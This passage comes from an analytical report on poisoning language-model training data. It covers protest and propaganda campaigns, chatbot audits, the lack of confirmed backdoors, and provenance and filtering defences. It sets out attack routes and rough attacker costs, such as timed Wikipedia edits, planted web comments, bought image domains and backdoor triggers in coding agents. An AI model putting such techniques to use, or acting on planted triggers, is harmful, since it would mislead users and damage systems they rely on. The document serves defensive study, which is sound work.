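Hu and colleagues expect models far larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate was still rising with model size at 4 billion weights. They are extrapolating from three sizes to models hundreds of times larger, which also get much longer post-training. Many developers now add a training stage between pretraining and post-training with a higher concentration of high-quality text, and its effect on planted backdoors is unknown.

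## Deliberate poisoning seen on the live web

People already publish text hoping that AI models will learn from it, whether to protest against AI or to promote a government or a product. To show that one of them has poisoned a model, an investigator needs evidence that someone published the text, that a crawler collected it, and that a model behaves differently after training on it. Most public reports establish the first point and then cite a chatbot's answer, which may have come from a live web search rather than from training. Google could observe spammers' attempts to skew Gmail's filter from inside its own systems, but outsiders studying these campaigns lack that access.

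### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI crawlers to an almost endless supply of bad training data. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs, according to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. On its website, the project says that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies, but this claim rests on the insider's word.

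By April, a Reddit community named after the project aimed to feed crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026). At about four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, enough to match the size of Dolma 3's final mix in 24 days. But the terabyte is only a target for how much text to serve. Neither report gives the number of participating sites or the amount of text crawlers took, or shows any effect on a model.

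Crawlers would probably collect a lot of the poisoned text put on the web. IETF's *Feeding the Crawlers*, a set of slides from an internet standards meeting, describes a website for a fictitious company, built to attract bots with large amounts of simple text. In five months of 2026, the site served a billion requests for 969 million different addresses, and five bots made more than three-quarters of the requests. The experiment measured only what crawlers collect, and a developer can still discard all of that text before training.

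Buggy code also seems like one of the easier payloads to train away. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the poison's share of the corpus, so a few hundred documents would do little. Developers can also have models practise programming tasks and score the code by running it, which penalises the mistakes that Poison Fountain tries to teach. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter argued that many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which poisoned data wouldn't affect. Poisoned data could still have some effect, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, but the argument is a good reason to doubt that bad web text alone could make coding models useless.

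### Protesters, pranksters and their critics

Artists had similar tools before Poison Fountain. Nightshade makes subtle changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. It is meant to discourage developers from copying artists' work without permission. Website owners complain that crawlers ignore their stated rules and overload small sites. LWN, a news site about free software, describes a program called iocaine that serves nonsense to bots that have got past other defences. A person would give up after a link or two, but a bot keeps downloading. The owner mainly wants to protect the site, so any harm to a model would be a side effect.

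TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned in August 2026 that poisoning could also harm people who never scraped anyone's website, for example if a model learned faulty code and passed it on to them. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that AI systems are often easy to manipulate but doubts that manipulating them counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

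The movement's best-known success probably didn't involve training. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search feature then repeated this as fact to people who asked whether he was dead. An automatically written summary, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the answer to poisoned training data. But AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that, less than three weeks after the supposed death, the answer cited a web page that had repeated the story, so the feature had evidently found the page through search. DuckDuckGo soon corrected the answer.

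In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google's AI repeated it within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain and release a chatbot in a day, so this AI too almost certainly found the page through live search, not through training as the post's title suggests.

Companies use the same technique to sell things. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking, peptide sellers have been secretly posting there so that chatbots will pick up what they write. A media researcher told AdNews that some people may see a brand campaign in what others call poisoning. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. Posts like these could still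 enter a later training corpus, but none of these reports tests whether they do.

### The Pravda network and Common Crawl

The Pravda network publishes on a much larger scale. According to The Decoder, it produced more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were mainly meant for machines because they are so hard for people to use, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The network only has to wait for automated collectors to take its articles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. That would make this passive poisoning. The intent is a reasonable inference from how the sites look and how few people read them.

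DFRLab looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl and then tested whether a model had learned other state-linked text. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model could not look up the article, so a close match is good evidence that it learned the text in training.

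| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Press release from Chinese state television, 2023 | Yes | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
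| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages without the article text | No |
| English-language Pravda articles | 37 by November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |

The Pravda articles multiplied a thousandfold in a year, but even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly collection of two billion items, they would have made up one item in 50,000. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore showed that crawlers collected Pravda's text and that a model learned some other state-linked text, but it did not show both for the same text.

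The model may have failed to reproduce Reliable Russian News because Meta filtered out the site. But word-for-word recall depends largely on how often a particular text is repeated, so the model could also have trained on thousands of different articles from the site without memorising any of them. Conversely, a model that can recite RT's article when given its first sentence won't necessarily make the same claims when a user asks about Ukraine.

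Some developers do remove this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers excluded the Pravda network's domains from its training data.

### What the chatbot audits measured

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, produced the most widely quoted figure on the Pravda network's influence. In March 2025 it reported how ten chatbots answered questions about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*. Seven chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests they used live search. The false claims in the other answers could have come from either search or training.

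*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes NewsGuard's explanation. In April 2025 the paper's researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts, each four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answered narrow questions about details mainstream news hadn't covered. The researchers blame "data voids", topics with so few reliable sources that a search returns bad ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

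Those criticisms seem fair, but the study can't rule out grooming, because flooding a neglected topic is one way to do it. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. They also tested the chatbots' web versions, which are connected to search engines, so their results are weak evidence of what the models learned in training.

A much larger study suggests that the Pravda network is a small part of the problem, at least in search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants, using Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election as a test case. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated.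 The numbers didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mainly attribute the citations to how assistants choose sources. The state-linked sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which is evidence against data voids as the main explanation.

Waight and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual corpora and showed that further pretraining on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government, as summarised in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026). In a follow-up on the blog solomonmg, one of Waight's co-authors reports that newer models complete state-media phrases much more often than the models in the original study did. This could be partly because newer models memorise more of their training data in general.

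Li and colleagues also measured how much state media is in FineWeb. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of English pages. Much of the recent shift happened because independent publishers began blocking crawlers. Languages with little text online are more exposed, and state media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. Governments presumably wrote most of these articles for human readers, so the articles can influence a model without anyone having tried to poison it.

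### Why these campaigns don't need a trigger

A protester who wants to make AI unreliable needs users to notice the failures, and a propagandist wants to reach everyone who asks about a war. A secret trigger would defeat both purposes, because almost nobody would type it. A backdoor is useful to someone, such as a thief targeting a company's coding agent, who can later get the trigger in front of a particular system and wants nobody to notice beforehand. That person has no reason to organize publicly on Reddit, so the campaigns that outsiders know about are a poor sample of all poisoning attempts.

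This difference also limits how far the 250-document figure applies to propaganda. The figure is for a rare trigger. Establishing a claim about Ukraine probably takes far more text, because that text has to outweigh everything else the model reads about the country. DFRLab nevertheless cites Souly and colleagues' experiment when it warns about the Pravda network, and a Czech article, volny.centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, presents 250 documents as enough to get information into a model.

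### Whether anyone has found a real backdoor

None of the cases above is a confirmed backdoor in a production model that investigators traced to scraped text. Lakera, an AI security company, describes a closer case. It says that in January 2025 researchers documented hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that had poisoned a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on that code. If the account is right, strangers' text did plant a lasting behaviour in a model's weights. But the account is a vendor's brief summary and concerns fine-tuning on a contaminated code collection, so it is weak evidence that the same thing has happened in the pretraining of a widely used model.

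There is also no good estimate of how common such attacks are. *Data poisoning*, from another security company, Vectra AI, found no incidence figure in any of the analyst reports or surveys it checked.

To confirm a case, an investigator would have to find the planted text in the developer's training data, then show that the trigger works with web search turned off. A similar model trained without the text should not respond to the trigger. Outsiders seldom have this data and usually don't know the trigger. Developers at least have the data, but they might not announce what they find.

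The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some widely used model contains a planted backdoor, and a 5% chance that somebody would have found and reported it by now. Both numbers are invented. After hearing no such report, the chance that a backdoor exists falls only to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

If poisoning made a model visibly worse at everything, the chance of a report might be 90%, and the same calculation would give about 1%. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that protesters haven't badly damaged a major model, but it hardly changes the odds that someone has planted a backdoor and is waiting to use it.

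## Provenance controls: what each one would block

A developer can make new backdoors harder to plant even without being able to tell whether a model already contains one. Provenance controls admit or exclude a document, and set its weight in the corpus, based on a record of where it came from, who wrote it and how it has changed. The same record can later help someone find and remove the document.

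Most of these controls come from ordinary computer security and record-keeping. Few people have tested them on language model training data, so much of this section is reasoning about how they would work.

### Hashes recorded when an image is listed

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The maker of an image list computes each image's hash when adding its address and publishes the two together. Anyone who later downloads the image can recompute the hash and discard the file if it doesn't match. People who do this check will not train on a new picture served by someone who has bought the lapsed domain.

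Carlini and colleagues proposed checking each downloaded image against its original hash to prevent split-view poisoning. This works very well but wastes a lot of data, because most images that change do so for harmless reasons. The researchers compared the CC-3M images downloaded in 2018 with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, even though expired domains hosted only about 1% of the dataset's images.

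A perceptual hash would lose fewer images, since it stays nearly the same when a site resizes or re-encodes a picture. But Carlini and colleagues rejected it because an attacker could alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matched the original's. Skipping only images on domains registered after the list came out might also lose fewer images. This would discard roughly the share on expired domains, but it would miss a hacked site or a domain that changed hands without lapsing.

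A hash can only show whether an image has changed since the hash was computed. If the publisher of a list of image addresses adds hashes two years after releasing it, any image swapped in the meantime gets a valid hash.

Publishing hashes doesn't help unless people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of celebrity faces, had hashes long before Carlini and colleagues studied them. The researchers looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes, and the one for PubFig required users to run a separate program. The six datasets that added hashes after the study have a similar weakness, because img2dataset checks them only if the user turns the option on.

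The check also assumes that everyone receives the same unaltered list. Someone who broke into the maker's systems could give one company a list with altered captions and matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each list, like the public logs of websites' security certificates. Users could then confirm that they all have the same list.

### Randomised and delayed snapshots

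Snapshot poisoning works because an attacker can predict when a program will copy a particular Wikipedia article. Copying the articles in random order would prevent this prediction, so the attacker would have to keep his edit online until the program reached the article.

Carlini and colleagues put the average time before someone reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If copying takes 24 hours in random order, the share of articles protected from a bad edit is about

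1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The remaining 10% is larger than the 6.5% estimated for well-timed edits under the current system, but the 6.5% counts every doubtful case as a failure for the attacker and the 10% does not, so randomising wouldn't necessarily make things worse. Still, the gain may be smaller than "90% protected" suggests. Editors undo half of all vandalism within five minutes, so a minority of long-lasting edits must account for most of the 2.5-hour average time to undo an edit, and an attacker could choose neglected articles where edits last.

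Delaying the release is more thorough. Wikimedia could copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Only about 10% of bad edits last a day, compared with 50% that last five minutes, so Carlini and colleagues describe a fivefold reduction in the bad edits that survive. For a timed attack the reduction is probably closer to threefold, because the attacker already has to edit about an hour before the article is copied, and 32% of bad edits last that long. Planting 250 documents would then take around 12,000 edits instead of 3,800.

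Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it changed its dumps. A developer could get much of the same protection without Wikimedia's help by comparing two dumps and keeping only the passages that appear in both. An attacker would then have to succeed twice with the same article. If the two attempts were independent, the chance of success would fall from 6.5% to about 0.4%. The developer would lose some recent text and all the legitimate sentences that editors had rewritten between the dumps.

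None of this helps against an edit that no editor recognises as bad. Carlini and colleagues warn that someone could make gradual changes that look valid to people and affect only a model.

### Marking what visitors wrote

A planted comment usually survives cleaning because the filters score the whole page. Graf and colleagues propose an extraction program that recognises comments, so that developers can remove them or filter them separately, for example by quality or age.

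Removing text written by visitors is the simplest choice, and a few corpora already exclude it. News sites and recipe blogs would lose little, but visitors wrote nearly everything worth reading on forums and question-and-answer sites.

A developer could also keep the comments on the page without training the model to predict them. The training loss becomes

−Σ m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

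where m_t is 0 for a token that a visitor wrote and 1 for any other token. The model still reads the comments when it predicts later text on the page. But if the trigger and the payload are both in a comment, no training step rewards the model for producing the payload after the trigger. Intermediate values of m_t would give comments some weight.

This control depends on recognising comments correctly, which could fail on a site with an unusual comment system. Text that a site's owner copies into an article also looks like the owner's own writing, as do sponsored articles and anything an intruder adds to a hacked page. Graf and colleagues have proposed this control but haven't tested it.

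### Less weight for pages with open forms

A developer could give less weight to whole pages where anyone can post without an account, instead of identifying each comment. Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comments allow this, so the rule would affect about 0.8% of all pages, a small loss.

Suppose a developer keeps only one in ten pages with open comment forms, chosen at random. An attacker who relied on those forms would need ten times as many comments to get 250 documents through, or about 63,000 instead of 6,300. An attacker willing to register accounts could avoid this filter by posting on the other 77% of pages with comments. The filter could also miss a page whose owner closed the form after the attacker posted but before the crawler arrived.

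Website software may be a better place to act. WordPress runs 66,541 of the 84,429 pages with open forms in Graf and colleagues' sample, or 79%. A stricter default setting in WordPress could therefore close many of these forms, though existing sites might keep their old settings. Graf and colleagues also recommend limiting how fast visitors can post and flagging repetitive comments. Site owners have their own reason to do this because spam annoys their readers.

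### Comparing a page across crawls

Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, so a developer can compare copies and see which text is new. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier if visitors have added text between crawls. A stricter rule would admit a comment to the training data only after it had appeared in two crawls some months apart, giving moderators time to remove it.

The rule of comparing crawls of the same page works best on sites that have moderators. On an abandoned blog, a planted comment can stay up for years, so an attacker can get past the rule by waiting. The rule would also flag active discussions, because honest visitors add comments all the time. Many pages appear in only one crawl, so there is nothing to compare.

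When Dolma 3's makers found several near-identical copies of a page, they kept the newest. A developer could instead keep the oldest, which would protect pages that existed before an attacker became interested in them but leave more outdated text in the corpus.

Comparing a site across visits might also reveal that its domain has changed owners. If a bakery's site turns into a software blog soon after someone re-registers its domain, the developer can treat it as a new site with no history. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that an honest page can also change between visits, with no realistic limit on how much. They suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. That could work for image captions but would exclude most original writing, which appears in only one place.

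### What sender authentication proves

The common email standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a domain's owner publish which servers may send its mail and a key for checking its digital signatures. The recipient's server uses these to test whether a message with a supplier's address really came through the supplier's domain.

Email authentication makes it harder to impersonate someone the company already trusts, but it doesn't identify who wrote a message or show that the message is harmless. An attacker can pass every check by registering a domain and setting up authentication correctly. He could also take over a former supplier's lapsed domain. Carlini and colleagues note that people have already used expired domains to take over the email addresses attached to them.

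The recipient's server has to authenticate the sender's domain when the message arrives and save the result. Years later, the domain's keys or owner may have changed, so a buyer of the archive may not be able to repeat the check. Removing personal data from the archive could also delete the saved result along with the sender's address.

### Separating outside mail from staff mail

A company's mail server usually records whether a message came from one of its own accounts. If the seller keeps that record in the export, the buyer can train only on messages that employees wrote. This would block a stranger's email more directly than trying to judge its contents.

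Employees quote and forward outside mail, though, so the exporter also has to strip out quoted passages. An attacker who has taken over an employee's account would still get through, as would text that an employee pasted into a report.

Removing outside messages loses a lot of context, since a reply that approves an invoice makes little sense without the invoice. As with web comments, the buyer could instead let the model read outside messages without training it to predict them. This helps less in a simulated office, where the agent has to read and act on outside mail to learn the job. Protection there depends on how the developer scores the agent's actions.

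### Quarantine and the records of an archive

Quarantine means holding data back until someone has examined it or until enough time has passed for problems to emerge. During the wait, security researchers may report a campaign or a mail provider may identify a sender as malicious. The buyer of an archive can also set a cut-off date, such as the day the seller filed for bankruptcy, and discard everything received later. For Spirit Airlines' email, which goes back to 2018, this would remove roughly an eighth of the years covered. The cut-off would not block an attacker who had emailed many companies at once before that date.

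A developer can use the waiting period to train a small model on a mix of the new data and normal data, then test the model. But like Nelson and colleagues' test for spam filters, this test would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

An email archive needs a record of who exported the mailboxes, which accounts they included, which firm cleaned the text and who has owned the archive since. If each party signs a hash of the files it hands over, a later buyer can tell whether a reseller added anything. The hash can't detect a poisoned message that was already in an employee's mailbox before the export.

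Privacy cleaning would remove the senders' addresses, but the cleaning firm could replace each outside sender's address with a random number. The buyer could then count and remove one sender's messages without learning who the sender was. The firm would have to protect the list that links numbers to people, and unusual messages might still reveal someone's identity.

### Limits per source

If a developer accepts at most c documents from each source, an attacker who needs 250 has to control at least 250/c sources. With a limit of ten documents per domain, the attacker would need 25 domains. These wouldn't cost much, but the attacker would have to make them look unrelated.

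Limiting how many images a dataset takes from each domain would do more against attackers who buy image domains. The low price that Carlini and colleagues calculated depends on finding cheap domains that each host many listed images. With a limit, the attacker would have to buy many domains that each supply few images.

A limit on how much text is taken from each website would miss most planted comments, because each one sits on a different person's website. A limit per author would be more useful, but a crawler can't detect that one person wrote comments under many names. For email, a company can limit how much it accepts from one small domain, but the same limit on a large free mail provider would also exclude mail from millions of honest people. If the company limits each address instead, an attacker can open more accounts.

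A limit on documents per domain also needs exceptions, because a cap of ten would remove nearly all of Wikipedia. A developer would have to exempt large, well-moderated sites, which would make those sites more attractive targets.

A developer could also limit how many documents from different sources contain the same very rare string. This targets the repetition that a backdoor needs, but it wouldn't catch a trigger made of ordinary words.

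### Records that let a developer withdraw data

Lineage records trace each document from its source to the models trained on it. They list the original address or archive, the time of collection, the programs that changed the text, and the training runs that used it. If someone discovers a poisoned page, the developer can find other documents from the same source and the models trained on them.

Without these records, the developer might know that a campaign took place but not whether any of its text survived cleaning. The records matter more when text has been rewritten, because the training text may no longer resemble the page it came from.

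To undo the poison's effect on a model, the developer has to correct the model or train again from an earlier saved copy. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run. On average, the model reads the first one after only

1/(250 + 1) ≈ 0.4%

of the run. Going back to the last completely clean copy would therefore save almost nothing.

Returning to a checkpoint where the model had trained on fewer than 100 poisoned documents would save more of the run, about 40%. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so continuing from that checkpoint on clean data might be safe. But they tested only one simple payload, which is too little evidence to rely on that number for a model that controls important systems.

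Keeping provenance records costs little compared with retraining, although billions of documents need a lot of entries. An attacker who obtained the records could learn exactly which of his documents got into the training data.

### Why a known origin does not make content safe

These records describe a document's history, which can be accurate even when the document is harmful. If a page was already poisoned when the dataset's maker computed its hash, the hash only ensures that everyone downloads the same poisoned page. An attacker can send signed email from a properly registered domain of their own. A stranger's text can also arrive through a trusted source, such as a comment published by a respected newspaper or a message forwarded by a reliable employee.

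Provenance still helps because it narrows down who could have written a document and makes related documents easier to find. It works best when the record lists a passage's writer separately from the organisation that hosted or sold it. For example, if a cooking site's owner never read a comment posted there, recording only the site describes the comment's source poorly.

### How much a filter would have to catch

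Developers could try to leave provenance aside and look for poison in the text itself. The difficulty is that the attacker needs only a few documents to get through. If N poisoned documents arrive and a filter removes a share r of them, the number left is N(1 − r). To leave fewer than 250, the filter needs

r > 1 − 250/N

| Poisoned documents that arrive | Share to remove to leave fewer than 250 | Share to remove to leave fewer than 100 |
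|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 75% | Over 90% |
| 10,000 | Over 97.5% | Over 99% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.75% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is a safer goal, since fewer than 250 documents may be enough to create a backdoor. Hu and colleagues likewise argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, but a filter would have little to detect in the ordinary technical prose they planted.

Developers could tolerate some false alarms. A filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of the 9.97 billion documents in Dolma 3's cleaned pool would discard about 10 million legitimate ones. Nobody could check them all by hand, but a developer who already throws away most of the web could do without them.

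Two filters that each catch 95% of the poison would together catch

1 − 0.05² = 99.75%

if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice they might both miss the same well-written documents. One person's poison also tends to share a style, so a filter that misses one document may miss most of them.

Screening is somewhat more effective than the table suggests, because getting 100,000 documents to the filter is also hard. At the rate implied by Graf and colleagues' estimate, that would take about 2.5 million comments on pages with comment sections. Catching a share r of the poison multiplies the attacker's work by 1/(1 − r), so if a filter catches 75%, the attacker must post four times as much. Suppose also that moderators and a waiting rule remove nine-tenths of the comments, and that lower weight for open forms removes nine-tenths of the rest. If these effects are independent, the filter and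 the two provenance controls together multiply the attacker's work by 4 × 10 × 10 = 400. The 6,300 comments originally needed become 2.5 million, which would be much harder to post unnoticed. All three effects are invented, but the example shows why imperfect controls are worth combining.

### Rewriting the training data

A rewriting model changes every document, so the developer doesn't have to decide which ones are poisoned. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tests this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, the method searches a collection of harmless examples for the most similar ones. It gives these and the original to a language model with 8 billion weights, with instructions to rewrite the original safely. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten data. Halloran and Bhatt call the method open-book benign rewriting (OBBR) because the rewriter can consult harmless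 text.

OBBR was tested against five known backdoor attacks on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Attack success was the share of triggered prompts that got a harmful answer, apparently with one try per prompt. The table compares OBBR with some of the other defences. The times are for one attack on the largest model and include rewriting, training and answering the test prompts.

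| Defence | Average attack success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| OBBR | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Same rewriting instructions, without the harmless examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| CROW, which changes how the model trains | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |

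Rewriting did better than the alternatives on average, and most of the improvement came from the rewriting itself. The harmless examples lowered attack success by another 9.5 points. Results varied by model, from 16.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 44.6% for the largest Llama model. CleanGen did slightly better than OBBR on that Qwen model.

OBBR weakens these backdoors but doesn't reliably remove them. An attack that works on 31% of triggered prompts is still useful to someone who can try several times.

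The harmless examples mattered more when the poison had no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same four models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and then asked them 323 dangerous questions. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 13% to 69%. OBBR reduced it to 31%, and plain paraphrasing to 62%. The weak result for paraphrasing fits Graf and colleagues' test, in which most planted claims survived when web pages were rewritten.

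In a separate test on a clean dataset, OBBR left the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks unchanged or slightly better. Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but it gives no minimum size for the improvement. The method also needs a collection of examples known to be harmless, so provenance remains a problem for that smaller set, though people could inspect it more carefully.

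OBBR increased total running time by 38.5%, but that figure probably doesn't carry over to pretraining. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote each example once and trained on it five times, whereas a pretraining run reads most documents only about once. By a common rule of thumb, a model does two calculations per weight for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. Rewriting a corpus with a model of 8 billion weights would therefore add about two-thirds to the computation needed to pretrain a model of the same size, and about 8% to that needed for a model of 70 billion weights. Both estimates leave out the harmless examples, which the rewriter also has to read.

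Nobody has shown that OBBR stops poison planted in pretraining data. A rewriter also processes only one document at a time, so it can't detect a pattern shared by hundreds of harmless-looking documents. And because the text it processes is untrusted, a prompt injection could alter its output.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee clean training data, so developers should also check an agent's actions before they take effect. Confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, could greatly reduce the damage from a malicious script, and limiting it to a list of approved commands might prevent it from running the script at all. Developers could also require a person to approve risky actions or have a separate classifier examine them.

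These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger, so they are especially useful against triggers such as ordinary file paths, which a developer can't remove from an agent's input without breaking its work. They also make agents slower and less capable, and people who see many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them.

The limits help only if the harmful action looks different from normal work. A list of approved commands wouldn't stop a coding agent from adding a subtle security hole to a program, because doing so resembles its job. Hu and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would last as well as theirs, and they didn't test any of these protections on their poisoned agents.

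### Official guidance and signs of adoption

The most direct official advice is *AI Data Security*, an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) released in May 2025 with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists its main recommendations: organisations should use trusted sources, record how they obtained and changed their data, and keep that record in a signed ledger that allows additions but no deletions. The sheet also recommends content credentials, which are signed details about a file's origin, and warns about datasets collected from across the web.

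Such a ledger would make secret changes easier to detect and data easier to withdraw, but it wouldn't stop a planted comment that a crawler recorded accurately. According to the copy of the sheet published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), data must also be free of malicious and unwanted content. That is a reasonable goal, but the figures above suggest that no developer could promise it for a corpus of billions of web pages.

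The advice is also aimed mainly at organisations that use AI in sensitive work. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it. Most of them buy pretrained models, so they would have to ask the supplier for records they can't create themselves.

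In NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues recommend publishing and checking hashes for web downloads, and caution that poison in a large corpus may be very difficult to find. Alt and colleagues, in the guide from Germany's federal office for information security, match countermeasures to risks but warn that some risk may remain even after an organisation applies every countermeasure.

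The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text. An outsider could learn from this that a model was trained on Common Crawl, but not which pages or comments were included. The summary is therefore more useful for public oversight than for finding 250 poisoned documents.

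Evidence of adoption is limited. The clearest case is still the six image datasets that now come with published hashes. Among text corpora, RefinedGAW's developers left out comments and TildeOpen's excluded the Pravda network's domains, but neither group measured whether this prevented a backdoor. The largest AI companies may have stronger controls that they don't describe publicly.

The table below shows how each control affects four of the routes described earlier. A dash means the control has little or no effect on that route.

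| Control | Bought image domain | Timed Wikipedia edit | Planted web comment | Outside email in a sold archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Block a swap made after hashing | – | – | Reveal changes made after export |
| Randomised or delayed snapshots | – | Reduce success, least on neglected articles | – | – |
| Marking visitors' text | – | – | Blocks comments that the extractor recognises | – |
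| Less weight for open forms | – | – | Raises the number needed, unless the attacker registers accounts | – |
| Comparison over time | – | Removes edits that editors revert | Removes comments that moderators delete | – |
| Sender authentication | – | – | – | Blocks impersonation only |
| Separating outside mail | – | – | – | Blocks all but quoted text and hijacked accounts |
| Quarantine and cut-off dates | – | Same as a delayed snapshot | Gives moderators time | Block late messages |
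| Limits per source | Raise the price | – | – | Raise the number of senders needed |
| Lineage records | Help with removal afterward | Help with removal afterward | Help with removal afterward | Help with removal, if sender labels survive |
| Rewriting text | – | Removes many odd triggers, keeps most claims | Removes many odd triggers, keeps most claims | Probably similar, but untested |
| Limits on agents' actions | – | Contain harmful commands | Contain harmful commands | Contain harmful commands |
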